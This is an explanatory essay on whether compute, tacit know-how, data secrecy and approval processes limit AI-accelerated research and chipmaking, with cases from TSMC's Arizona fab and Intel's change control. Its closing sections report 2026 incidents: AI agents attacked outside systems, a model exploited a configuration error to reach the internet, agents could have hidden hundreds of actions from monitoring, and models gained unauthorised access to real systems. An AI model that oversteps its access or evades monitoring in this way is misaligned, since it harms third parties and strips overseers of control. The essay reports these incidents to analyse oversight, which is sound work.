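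Even the 2024 ratio is uncertain. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures are probably based on different divisions between research and training. Staff numbers also include people who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses based on job advertisements and salary websites.

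The paper does show that much depends on the size of the smallest experiment from which a laboratory can learn something about its largest models. The history of AI research offers some evidence on this.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the biggest advances needed a lot of compute. His team at the University of Chicago sorted past improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly in large models, then tested some of them on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements of the first kind together let the model reach the same quality with about 3.5 times less compute. Josephson compares this with gains of 10 to 50 times or more from the second kind, mainly the Transformer. He estimates that the second kind accounts for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

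The experiments are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear from the numbers. Of the improvements that supposedly need scale, the team tested only multi-query attention, which saves memory when a finished model is in use. The test measured training efficiency, so it could hardly have shown that benefit.

A more basic objection is that the Transformer was discovered with little compute. The final runs in the original work took about $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, roughly ten million times fewer than a frontier training run in 2025. A single modern AI chip could do them in hours. The Transformer's advantage over older designs was already clear at that scale. So an improvement may help large models most and still be easy to discover in small ones.

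Small runs sometimes predict large ones very well. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's performance from runs with a thousandth of its compute. But according to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. The Transformer may also be an unusually easy case, because such a large improvement is hard to miss. A 5% improvement is much easier to confuse with noise and less certain to hold in a larger model.

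Josephson accepts that laboratories do not need constant frontier-sized runs. He thinks they learn most from mid-sized experiments, on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. These are small next to a frontier run but would have been enormous a few years ago, so the size of a "small" experiment may keep growing as the largest models do. AI researchers could still do much better than human researchers with the same chips, but this is a real obstacle to Davidson's hope that laboratories can learn from ever smaller fractions of their compute.

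Even if small experiments can find every important idea, a fixed amount of computing power might limit how much those ideas help. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without a series of well-known improvements, which together gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

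They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, at several model sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. For most of the newer refinements to the Transformer, the reduction in compute did not grow in this way.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute that notable models used in 2023 and could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. Two changes made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The switch from the LSTM to an early form of the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7.

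On this account, much of what looks like steady discovery came from using a few discoveries at ever larger scale. This also weakens Davidson's historical argument, because growing training runs may explain why progress continued despite fewer near-frontier experiments. That source of progress would disappear if training compute were fixed.

The estimate requires a huge extrapolation, however. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post, points out that the experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ operations, or below $10^{17}$ for the LSTM, while the conclusions extend to $10^{23}$. He also thinks better data explains a large part of past progress. Capabilities improved over the year before his February 2026 post without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale. If AI researchers could keep producing better training data and practice tasks on the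 same chips, computing power would limit their research less.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest another way AI research could progress despite limited compute. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A laboratory with a fixed supply would have reason to look for a different kind of algorithm, which researchers have had little incentive to do until now. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

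Ho leans towards thinking that compute is a strong limit and Davidson leans the other way, but their forecasts are close. Ho gives about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year. Davidson gives 10% to 40% for nearly the same event, without any new hardware. An improvement that large would equal more than ten years of progress if software efficiency normally triples each year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) considers a smaller speed-up, and gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Compute could therefore prevent a 100,000-fold improvement in a year and still allow very fast progress.

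### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself yet

Progress can also slow without reaching a ceiling, because good ideas get harder to find. At $r = 0$, extra labour always helps, but it helps less the more weight compute has. If compute's weight is two thirds, labour's is one third, which cuts the returns to research threefold. Ho and Whitfill find that this puts all their estimates of the returns below 1, the level they must exceed for the feedback loop to speed up. Davidson thinks the returns at $r = 0$ would be comfortably high enough for that. He could still be right if better software lets useful experiments run on less compute, since that would offset much of the loss from fixed compute.

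Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is strong enough today. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model it does if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so they set this at 1.
- The proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability, which nobody has measured well.
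- The number of points that a given improvement in algorithms adds. They put this at about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement, on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

One more point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

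Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close this is from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach it.

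The fourfold figure is probably too high, partly because faster engineers do not speed up research by the same factor when experiments take as long as before. Technical workers in a wider survey by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

But the threshold is no more certain than the 9%. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, while Ho's best guess is about ten times. Using his figure in the same calculation, with research effort still growing threefold, lowers the threshold to about 7%. The fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the twofold gain would not. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

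On the most cautious reading, the loop has probably been too weak on average to sustain itself since early 2025. But an average over 16 points is weak evidence about the latest point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is growing.

They also warn that acceleration might be brief. If training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to a factor of two. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other half.

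Some evidence suggests that today's agents run short of ideas before they run short of compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, including chips for experiments. People kept finding improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. On that task, better researchers would have helped more than a larger budget. If agents become more capable, compute might become the tighter limit.

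### Giving comparable teams different compute budgets

Past spending can't show whether compute limits AI research more than labour does, because laboratories hired people and bought chips at the same time, often for the same reasons. A laboratory could learn much more by varying the amounts in an experiment. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute, which would show whether extra researchers contribute more when they have extra chips.

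The differences would have to be very large. By the formula with $a = 0.5$, doubling labour at fixed compute makes progress 1.41 times as fast if $r = 0$ and 1.33 times as fast if $r = -1$, and no experiment with a few dozen researchers could reliably tell those apart. With 1,000 times the labour, progress would be 32 times as fast if $r = 0$, where there is no ceiling, but only about twice as fast if $r = -1$, where the ceiling is 2.

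A laboratory cannot give one team 1,000 times as many people as another, but it could give one team 1,000 times as many AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest as a cheaper substitute. The laboratory would have to count the compute that runs the agents separately from the compute for their experiments. It would also need agents that do not run out of ideas, or the results would mostly reflect the agents' limits rather than the effect of compute. An even cheaper option is to survey managers on how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but their guesses are unlikely to be accurate enough to distinguish 1.33 times the current output from 1.41 times.

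The teams would also need a goal that cannot be met with small models alone. Each team could spend several months looking for ways to train a better model, using experiments of any size within its budget. The laboratory would then test every team's best ideas in the same much larger training run. If the teams with little compute and many agents did nearly as well as the others, small experiments would be enough, and labour could replace most of the missing compute. If their ideas worked only in small models, near-frontier experiments would be the limit. Only a few companies have enough chips for such large runs, and each run would take chips away from the models they plan to sell.

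## Unwritten know-how and secret data

An AI system with plenty of computing power may still lack the information it needs to run a fab or train a frontier model. People often attribute this to tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down. Information can also be missing because companies keep data secret, sensors miss important signals, or some events are too rare to learn from. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

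### Four kinds of missing information

In a fab, tacit knowledge often concerns a single machine. Jones and Abbas point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no two machines are identical, even when built to be, and that technicians learn a machine's quirks over years. A technician might know that one etcher needs an extra test wafer after standing idle, but never have written this into the procedure. In model training, an engineer may see a loss spike and let the run continue. The log records the spike and the decision, but not why the engineer thought the spike was harmless. An AI system could learn such things if experts explained them or if it saw enough of their decisions.

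A foundry's yield records are already in a database, but outsiders cannot see them. The same is true of most laboratories' mid-training recipes. An outside AI system mainly needs permission to use this information.

Some signals never reach a database. A technician may feel a twisted O-ring before any instrument detects it. Model training has fewer such gaps because it happens inside computers, but a defective chip can return a wrong number without anything recording the error. Engineers could catch many of these errors by running each calculation on two chips, if they were willing to pay for it. To record what the technician feels, a fab may need a sensor that nobody has built yet.

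Rare events are hard to learn from even when the records are complete and open. A fab may see a particular pump fault only a few times a year. Meta's log of its Llama 3 run contains six interruptions from silent errors. Laboratories also complete few frontier training runs, so they have few examples of the problems that can arise late in a run.

### If every chip worker vanished

In Cotra and Lee, Lee imagines that every chip worker vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He estimates that restarting the fabs would take decades, mainly because thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge of very specific things, such as which settings prevent a certain problem on a certain machine. An AI system that had only read the textbooks would lack much of the same knowledge.

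How long the restart would take depends on what else the workers left behind. If the company's computers survived, the newcomers would also have the process recipes, maintenance procedures and years of sensor readings. They would still have trouble when a machine drifted and its old settings stopped working, because the files might not explain why anyone had chosen them. Lee's estimate of decades is more plausible if the files disappear too.

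Cotra's first reply is that companies will already have trained AI on the experts' work. This requires companies to do the training while the experts are still there and to record enough of what the experts do. Lee accepts that some AI system might by then have the information other AI systems need, but he questions how complete it would be.

Her second reply is that AI could learn from the textbooks and by trial and error. This requires no experts, but the AI would need wafers, time and machines it could risk damaging. It might also infer some of what the sensors miss from indirect signs, as engineers do.

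### What TSMC had to move to Arizona

At its first fab in Arizona, TSMC has tried to pass chipmaking know-how to a new workforce. It planned to copy a working 5-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. According to Chang's *Why is TSMC Building a Fab in the American Desert?* (2022), engineers wrote out production and maintenance procedures, drew detailed charts of the production flow, and translated the material into English.

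TSMC also sent new American employees to Tainan for 12 to 18 months of on-site training. They began arriving in April 2021, and AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022) put their number at 600. Many had just left university, and translation errors in TSMC's software sometimes made their tasks hard to learn.

The news site Rest of World, which interviewed more than 20 current and former employees in 2024, heard harsher accounts. Nearly all communication in the fab was in Mandarin or Taiwanese. Some trainees said they mostly watched, and one compared this to watching a teacher solve 500 maths problems without getting to try any. Each American was supposed to have a Taiwanese colleague as a guide, but some guides had just come from other production lines and did not know the process well. Because of secrecy, staff also could not upload work documents to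 Google to translate them. The American employees said at least dozens of trainees left before finishing.

TSMC moved experienced people too. In 2022, about 300 Taiwanese employees were preparing to go to Arizona. By 2024, the site had about 2,200 staff, roughly half of them from Taiwan. Toyota did something similar in the 1980s, when coordinators from Japan worked behind the scenes at its American plants.

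Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production from late 2024 to 2025. TSMC's chairman blamed a shortage of people who could install equipment in a fab. Quartz cited a report that more than 500 experienced workers would come from Taiwan to help. Construction unions complained of safety hazards and questioned whether TSMC was looking for an excuse to bring in cheap labour.

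The fab then began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, about when TSMC had originally hoped to start. TSMC describes this as "earlier than scheduled" in its 2024 annual report, but it was early only by the revised schedule.

TSMC's Arizona fab had good yields within months of making its first engineering wafers in April 2024. By October, its yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, according to Hawkins's *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push* (2024). The figure came from someone who heard a webinar by the head of TSMC's American division, and a TSMC spokesperson declined to comment on it directly. In its annual report, TSMC claims only that yields were comparable. In July 2026, its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said they were "as good as" those of the flagship fab in Taiwan, according to The Korea Times'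 *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips* (2026).

TSMC seems to be getting faster at setting up fabs abroad. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that the time required has fallen from about six quarters to four or five. Even so, TSMC completed the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 and does not expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

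### How far Arizona tests the argument

Volume production in Arizona began about three and a half years after the first trainees arrived in Tainan, and the fab was still under construction for much of that time. So a chipmaker can teach a new workforce to run an existing process in years rather than decades. But about a thousand of the Arizona staff came from Taiwan, while the workers in Lee's thought experiment would have no teachers. Restarting an industry without any experts would presumably take longer, though the Arizona case is of little use in estimating how much longer.

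It is also unclear how much the written procedures contributed. If the American trainees learned as little as some of them said, the Taiwanese staff may have been responsible for most of the good yield. A useful test would be whether the yield holds up after most of them go home.

The Arizona fab copied a process that TSMC had already developed, which is easier than starting with a new one. Huang told The Korea Times that TSMC has to introduce its most advanced processes in Taiwan, where research and production staff can work closely together. TSMC considers moving a process abroad only once the process is stable. This suggests that engineers still pass on a lot of know-how in person while they solve a new process's problems, before anyone can write reliable instructions.

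Lee suspected that the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge was the main obstacle to making more chips in America. TSMC has mostly complained about other obstacles. Huang named construction workers and infrastructure in 2026, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026) adds water, power and visas for overseas staff. The 2023 shortage of equipment installers fits Lee's view better, since TSMC had to send experienced people to fill it.

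The case gives some support to Cotra's first reply. TSMC wrote down a great deal once it had a reason to pay engineers to do it, and its own AI systems could presumably read the result. While the Arizona fab was delayed, some engineers hired to run its production lines worked remotely for the fab in Tainan. At least part of their job must therefore rely on information sent over a network, which an AI system could also use.

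But if watching experts was not enough for trained engineers, it may not be enough for AI, which might also need to practise on real machines or very good simulations of them. Arizona provides no evidence for Cotra's second reply, because nobody there had to rediscover the process by trial and error.

### Who holds the data about a chip

An AI system that learned from records instead of people would need data from several companies. The chipmaker has the recipes, the machines' sensor readings, and the measurement and test results. The machine supplier knows how its machines work inside and hears about faults from many customers. The chip designer knows what each circuit does and can learn which chips fail in use.

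These companies share only part of what they know with one another. A foundry collects hundreds of terabytes of data about its wafers and reduces them to a process design kit of a few gigabytes, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI-Driven Collaboration*. The kit describes how the transistors should behave and how much they may vary, but it does not need to identify which etching chamber produced the worst ones. An AI model trained on the kit could therefore check a layout but could not find the cause of a yield problem. TSMC's AI Design Kit puts more of the foundry's knowledge into a form that agents can use, but it is also for design work.

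The data needed to explain a chip failure can be split among several companies. If some chips fail after six months in a data centre, the designer may be able to identify the faulty circuit, the foundry can look up which machines processed the wafers they came from, and the equipment supplier may know that a part in one of those machines has worn out early at other fabs.

Suppliers and fabs already exchange a lot of data to keep machines running. PDF Solutions, a company that sells data software to chipmakers, owns a private network that connects more than 300 manufacturing sites with over 100 equipment makers and carries exabytes (billions of gigabytes) a year. Fabs control access tightly, in some cases down to which buttons on a machine's screen an outside engineer may use. Companies tend to share more in a crisis, when they need one another's help.

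Companies probably avoid pooling the data mostly for commercial reasons. A foundry's recipes and yields would be very useful to its rivals, and a machine supplier also sells to those rivals. Designers that use the same foundry often compete and would not want it to share details of their chips.

Pooling data would help most with rare faults. If a fault affects each machine of a certain type about once in ten years, a fab with 50 of these machines would see five cases a year, while a supplier with data from 2,000 would see 200. Cases from other fabs would be less useful than a fab's own, because machines and products differ, but five cases a year are very few to learn from.

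A chipmaker can train AI on its own records without anyone else's permission. Secrecy is a bigger problem for an AI company that wants to run fabs itself. TSMC would have little reason to share its data if the AI company could later use what it learned to help Samsung.

### Why machine learning has disappointed fabs

Chipmakers' own AI projects have often failed even with access to the data. In an undated article for the trade association SEMI, David Meyer, co-founder of the industrial AI company Lynceus, wrote that AI had largely failed to deliver in chipmaking. He blamed fragile models, predictions that engineers could not act on, unreliable data systems and poorly organised teams.

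Some of the models had looked accurate only because their developers tested them badly. If ten wafers in 10,000 are faulty, a model that labels every wafer good is right 99.9% of the time but finds none of the faulty ones. Choosing test wafers at random also makes a model look better than it is, because it may have trained on wafers made after the ones in the test. And a model can easily ignore a gas pressure that has never varied, although a sudden change in it could ruin an entire lot of wafers.

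Even a correct warning may not help if the engineer cannot tell how reliable it is, where the problem lies or what to do about it. The data may also arrive late or in the wrong form. Fabs often keep sensor readings, test results and maintenance logs in separate databases, and many are not connected to the internet.

AI also has the least data during the development of a new process, when it could save the most time. As Jones and Abbas explain, a fab has to process many wafers before it has enough data to train a model. By then it may be in full production with other methods that work, and switching to AI would put its yield at risk.

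Jones and Abbas reviewed 25 papers and found mixed results. One model, trained on three months of production data, improved yield at the final test by 27.2%. Another detected only 65% of failed attempts to tune the beam of an ion implanter. A third, which used reinforcement learning to schedule wafers, did no better than a standard method. The reviewers found no system that changed a machine's settings to correct the problems it detected.

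There has been some progress since, though the evidence comes mostly from vendors. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the Japanese chipmaker Renesas used PDF Solutions' software to automate up to 90% of the analysis of yield problems across about 2,000 products, though engineers still do the deeper analysis. PDF Solutions also describes agents that use results from one stage of testing to adjust the next without human involvement. Deciding how long to test a finished chip is much less risky than changing an etching recipe, because a mistake is less likely to ruin the chip.

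Fabs still leave most of their data unused. PDF Solutions found that its customers examine only about 5% of the manufacturing data they store, partly because data scientists spend around 80% of their time finding, cleaning and matching records. Current AI agents are good at the programming this work requires, so they may be able to remove that obstacle fairly soon. Companies seldom publish their failures, so it is hard to say how much the success rate has improved overall.

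### What AI laboratories keep to themselves

Leading AI laboratories also have private records, including the logs of their training runs and experiments. Outsiders cannot measure how much know-how these contain, but open projects give some indication. Hugging Face guesses that two or three people could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which suggests that most of the necessary knowledge is public. The K2 Team's published account of its training also suggests this. But neither example shows that outsiders know enough to match the best models, and a team may also fall behind because it has fewer chips or worse data.

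The most valuable private records may be those of failed experiments, because researchers usually don't publish ideas that failed at full scale. If a laboratory tested 200 ideas at large scale and published the 20 it kept, an outside AI system might still use a lot of computing power testing the other 180.

A laboratory's own agents can avoid this waste if they can read the records. Attendance has dropped at some of OpenAI's internal help sessions, which suggests that agents can already answer questions people used to ask colleagues, although many of those questions may have been routine.

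Even with access to the logs, an AI system may not learn why researchers made an important decision, because they may have discussed it in conversation and recorded only the result. Logs can also be misleading. Engineers are more likely to intervene when a loss spike looks dangerous, so the runs in which they intervened may turn out worse on average than the runs they left alone. An AI system that learned only from these outcomes could wrongly conclude that intervening does harm. To determine whether it does, the system would need to know why the engineers acted, or to test both choices on copies of the same run, which is cheap for a small model but very expensive for a frontier one.

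Still, if Lee's thought experiment were set in an AI laboratory and every researcher vanished, the code, saved models and logs would remain. Outside programmers could probably restart an interrupted training run long before anyone could restart an abandoned fab. Unwritten know-how may also become less important as agents do more of the research, because they work in text and code and can easily record what they tried. Their stated reasons may not always be accurate, but the records would at least show which experiments they ran and what happened.

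## Approval, review and accountability

An AI system could have all of a fab's records and know-how and still lack permission to change a recipe. Fabs restrict changes because one bad setting can ruin thousands of wafers before anyone notices. Companies usually check code less strictly, by having a colleague read each change, but agents now write code faster than colleagues can read it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training because they were not confident they could contain their models.

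A company could abolish most of these rules in a day, but it could not end a shortage of EUV mirrors that quickly. How firmly the rules limit AI therefore depends on what the company would risk by abolishing them.

### How a fab changes a recipe

Suppose a fab puts 1,000 wafers a day through an etching step, and an engineer makes the etch two seconds longer. If this causes a fault that shows up only in an electrical test four weeks later, 28,000 wafers will have gone through the step by then. The fab cannot undo an etch, so it may have to scrap them all.

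Intel found that even well-meant improvements could be expensive. *Evaluation of Continuous Batch Processing for Vertical Diffusion Furnaces* (Fong, 1998), a thesis based on work at the company, describes how yields fell whenever Intel moved a process to a new fab, then slowly recovered. New fabs could choose their own equipment and methods as long as the chips matched a list of measurements. But the process steps interacted in ways engineers did not fully understand, which made the resulting problems hard to trace.

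Intel responded with a rule called Copy Exactly. A new fab had to reproduce the original down to the lengths and bends of its pipes. The fabs then had to stay identical, so a change at one had to be made at all of them.

The table shows how the longer etch would go through the approval process that Fong describes, assuming that the etch might lower the yield and needs a trial on production wafers.

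| Stage | What the engineer does | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Suggests the longer etch and explains the reason | Etching engineers from all the fabs |
| Preliminary paper | Sets out the tests and the criteria for success before collecting data | Integration and reliability team, then change control board |
| Experiment | Runs trial wafers and summarises the results | Etching engineers |
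| Pilot | Asks to run about 30 days of wafers that Intel will sell | Integration and reliability team, then change control board |
| Release | Presents all the results and a plan for introducing the change | All three groups |

That makes nine approvals. The groups met weekly, so the approvals could take nine weeks if no two fell in the same week. Processing the wafers would take longer, because a change like this needed yield or electrical results from the end of the line, and at today's cycle times an early step in an advanced process might be 14 weeks or more from the end. The pilot would add another month, so even instant approval would shorten the whole procedure by no more than about a third.

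Fong himself took a simpler change through the process. It concerned how furnaces load wafers and needed no pilot. Engineers at one fab wanted each furnace to start a new batch before anyone had measured the last one. This would save time, but if the furnace drifted, Intel would lose two batches instead of one. Other fabs objected, and the engineers settled on a version in which the new batch waits for the measurements.

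A member of the change control board then asked whether wafers waiting inside the furnace would collect more particles. Another engineer asked whether the heat would grow oxide on them. Small experiments showed no significant problem in either case. Fong suspected that an older paper already contained the particle test. Finding it could have saved a week, but he had no good way to search the archive.

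AI agents could do much of this work now. They could search old papers, raise objections based on physics, plan experiments and check the results against criteria people set beforehand. A fab could also approve a range of settings and let software choose within it. But someone would still have to approve the range and answer for the loss if it was wrong.

Fong's account is from 1998, but Intel still transfers new processes identically from a central development fab. The rules also apply to suppliers. Brooks Automation's *Change Control Training for Suppliers* (2025) tells companies that make parts for its equipment to treat every part as under strict change control, including materials and procedures from their own suppliers. Some parts fall under Copy Exactly, which requires notice and approval, so an AI system that found a better way to make one could not use it until the change was approved.

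Other chipmakers may use less rigid rules. *Systematic control of cross fabrication (fab) engineering changes* (Tu, 2004), a patent application for foundries, proposes that a fab must get permission from a technical board before it changes anything. Under this proposal, the fab makes a trial run, which other fabs may repeat. The application does not show that any foundry works this way.

Some changes also need the customer's consent. A carmaker that has spent months testing a chip's reliability may want to repeat some tests after the foundry changes how it makes the chip. In Fong's account, few changes reached this stage once a product was in production. When one does, faster engineering at the foundry does not help much, because the foundry must still wait for the customer to be satisfied.

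### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Software companies have a simpler form of change control. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before the company merges it into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In the final month, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

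AI probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, with coworkers whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group to account for general trends. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%. Neither result is clearly different from zero, but these methods may understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company gave them unlimited access to the tools, so most companies would probably gain less.

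Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped largely by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

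People did about as much careful reviewing as before, but the company still shipped the extra code. It did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but neither measure would reveal code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

Another study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found that much of the gain in coding disappears before release. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents were added and 180% with autonomous ones. But the developers produced only 50% more projects and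 30% more releases, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Four app marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which corresponds to $r=-3$ in the formula for combining compute and labour. If human effort replaces compute in that formula, and AI and human effort have equal weights, unlimited AI effort would raise output by at most 26% ($0.5^{-1/3} \approx 1.26$). The equal weights are only an illustration, and the limit would disappear if AI could do the human part too.

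The study does not show how much of the shortfall comes from review. A release may also wait for testing, a product decision or enough new features to justify it. Since developers chose whether to use AI, those who did may also have differed from the developers they were matched with in ways the data do not capture.

Code review has also declined at organisations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 of them and up to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removes this gap. The share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently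 developers who run many agents at once.

Pull request records may understate how much review takes place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, but maintainers can read code without leaving a comment. Laboratories may also take more care with the private code for their largest training runs, where a bug does far more damage.

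### The training pauses of 2026

Review at AI laboratories also covers the models themselves, and in 2026 it stopped some training. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems in July, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have what OpenAI classes as critical hacking ability. OpenAI used the pause to better isolate its research computers and expand monitoring.

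The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It had teams of agents try to escape their test environments, then repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

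According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research also reported in October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

On 31 August, Anthropic said it had stopped external cybersecurity tests after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and had paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better detection system, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). It is unclear whether all of them have since reopened. In *Improving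 our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In October it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that the cutoff will last until the company is confident it can control and track what the agents do.

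OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, which is short compared with the four or five years it takes to build a fab. The new monitoring may delay work more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to the computing power used for the activity it covers, so the same chips can do about 17% less of that work. Software does most of the checking, but when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

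### Safety cases as a condition for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI applies the idea to training, before there is a finished model to deploy.

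卜 gives the fullest account of how this would work in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team writes the safety case, then someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A senior leader is also directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

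If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Training would then depend on people by design. If everyone left, the first unanswered priority alert would stop the run, even if the agents could finish it.

The procedure resembles Intel's, but reviewers at OpenAI have a harder question to answer. Intel's boards could compare a yield or particle count with a limit the engineer had set in advance. No single measurement shows that a model will behave well after more training, and good behaviour in a small run may not carry over to a large one. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

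The first guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had also introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow releases.

### Whether competition weakens these limits

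A company benefits from a check if

$$pD > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the check stops a harmful change, $D$ is the damage that change would do to the company, and $C$ is the cost of the check, including the delay. Competition raises $C$, because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to get ahead. More reliable AI lowers $p$. But more capable AI with access to more systems can raise $D$, because a single mistake can do more harm.

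The best argument that the limits will weaken is that people will stop adding anything to the decision. The AI commentator thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, expects companies to remove them from the process once that happens. The limits could weaken without anyone abolishing review, because a rule that a person must sign can last long after that person has stopped reading. At the software company in the study by He and colleagues, people approved more code without comment, the usual measures of quality stayed flat, and the company had little reason to slow down.

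AI laboratories show some sign of the same pressure. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit the company and wrote in October that its pace left too little room for care, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

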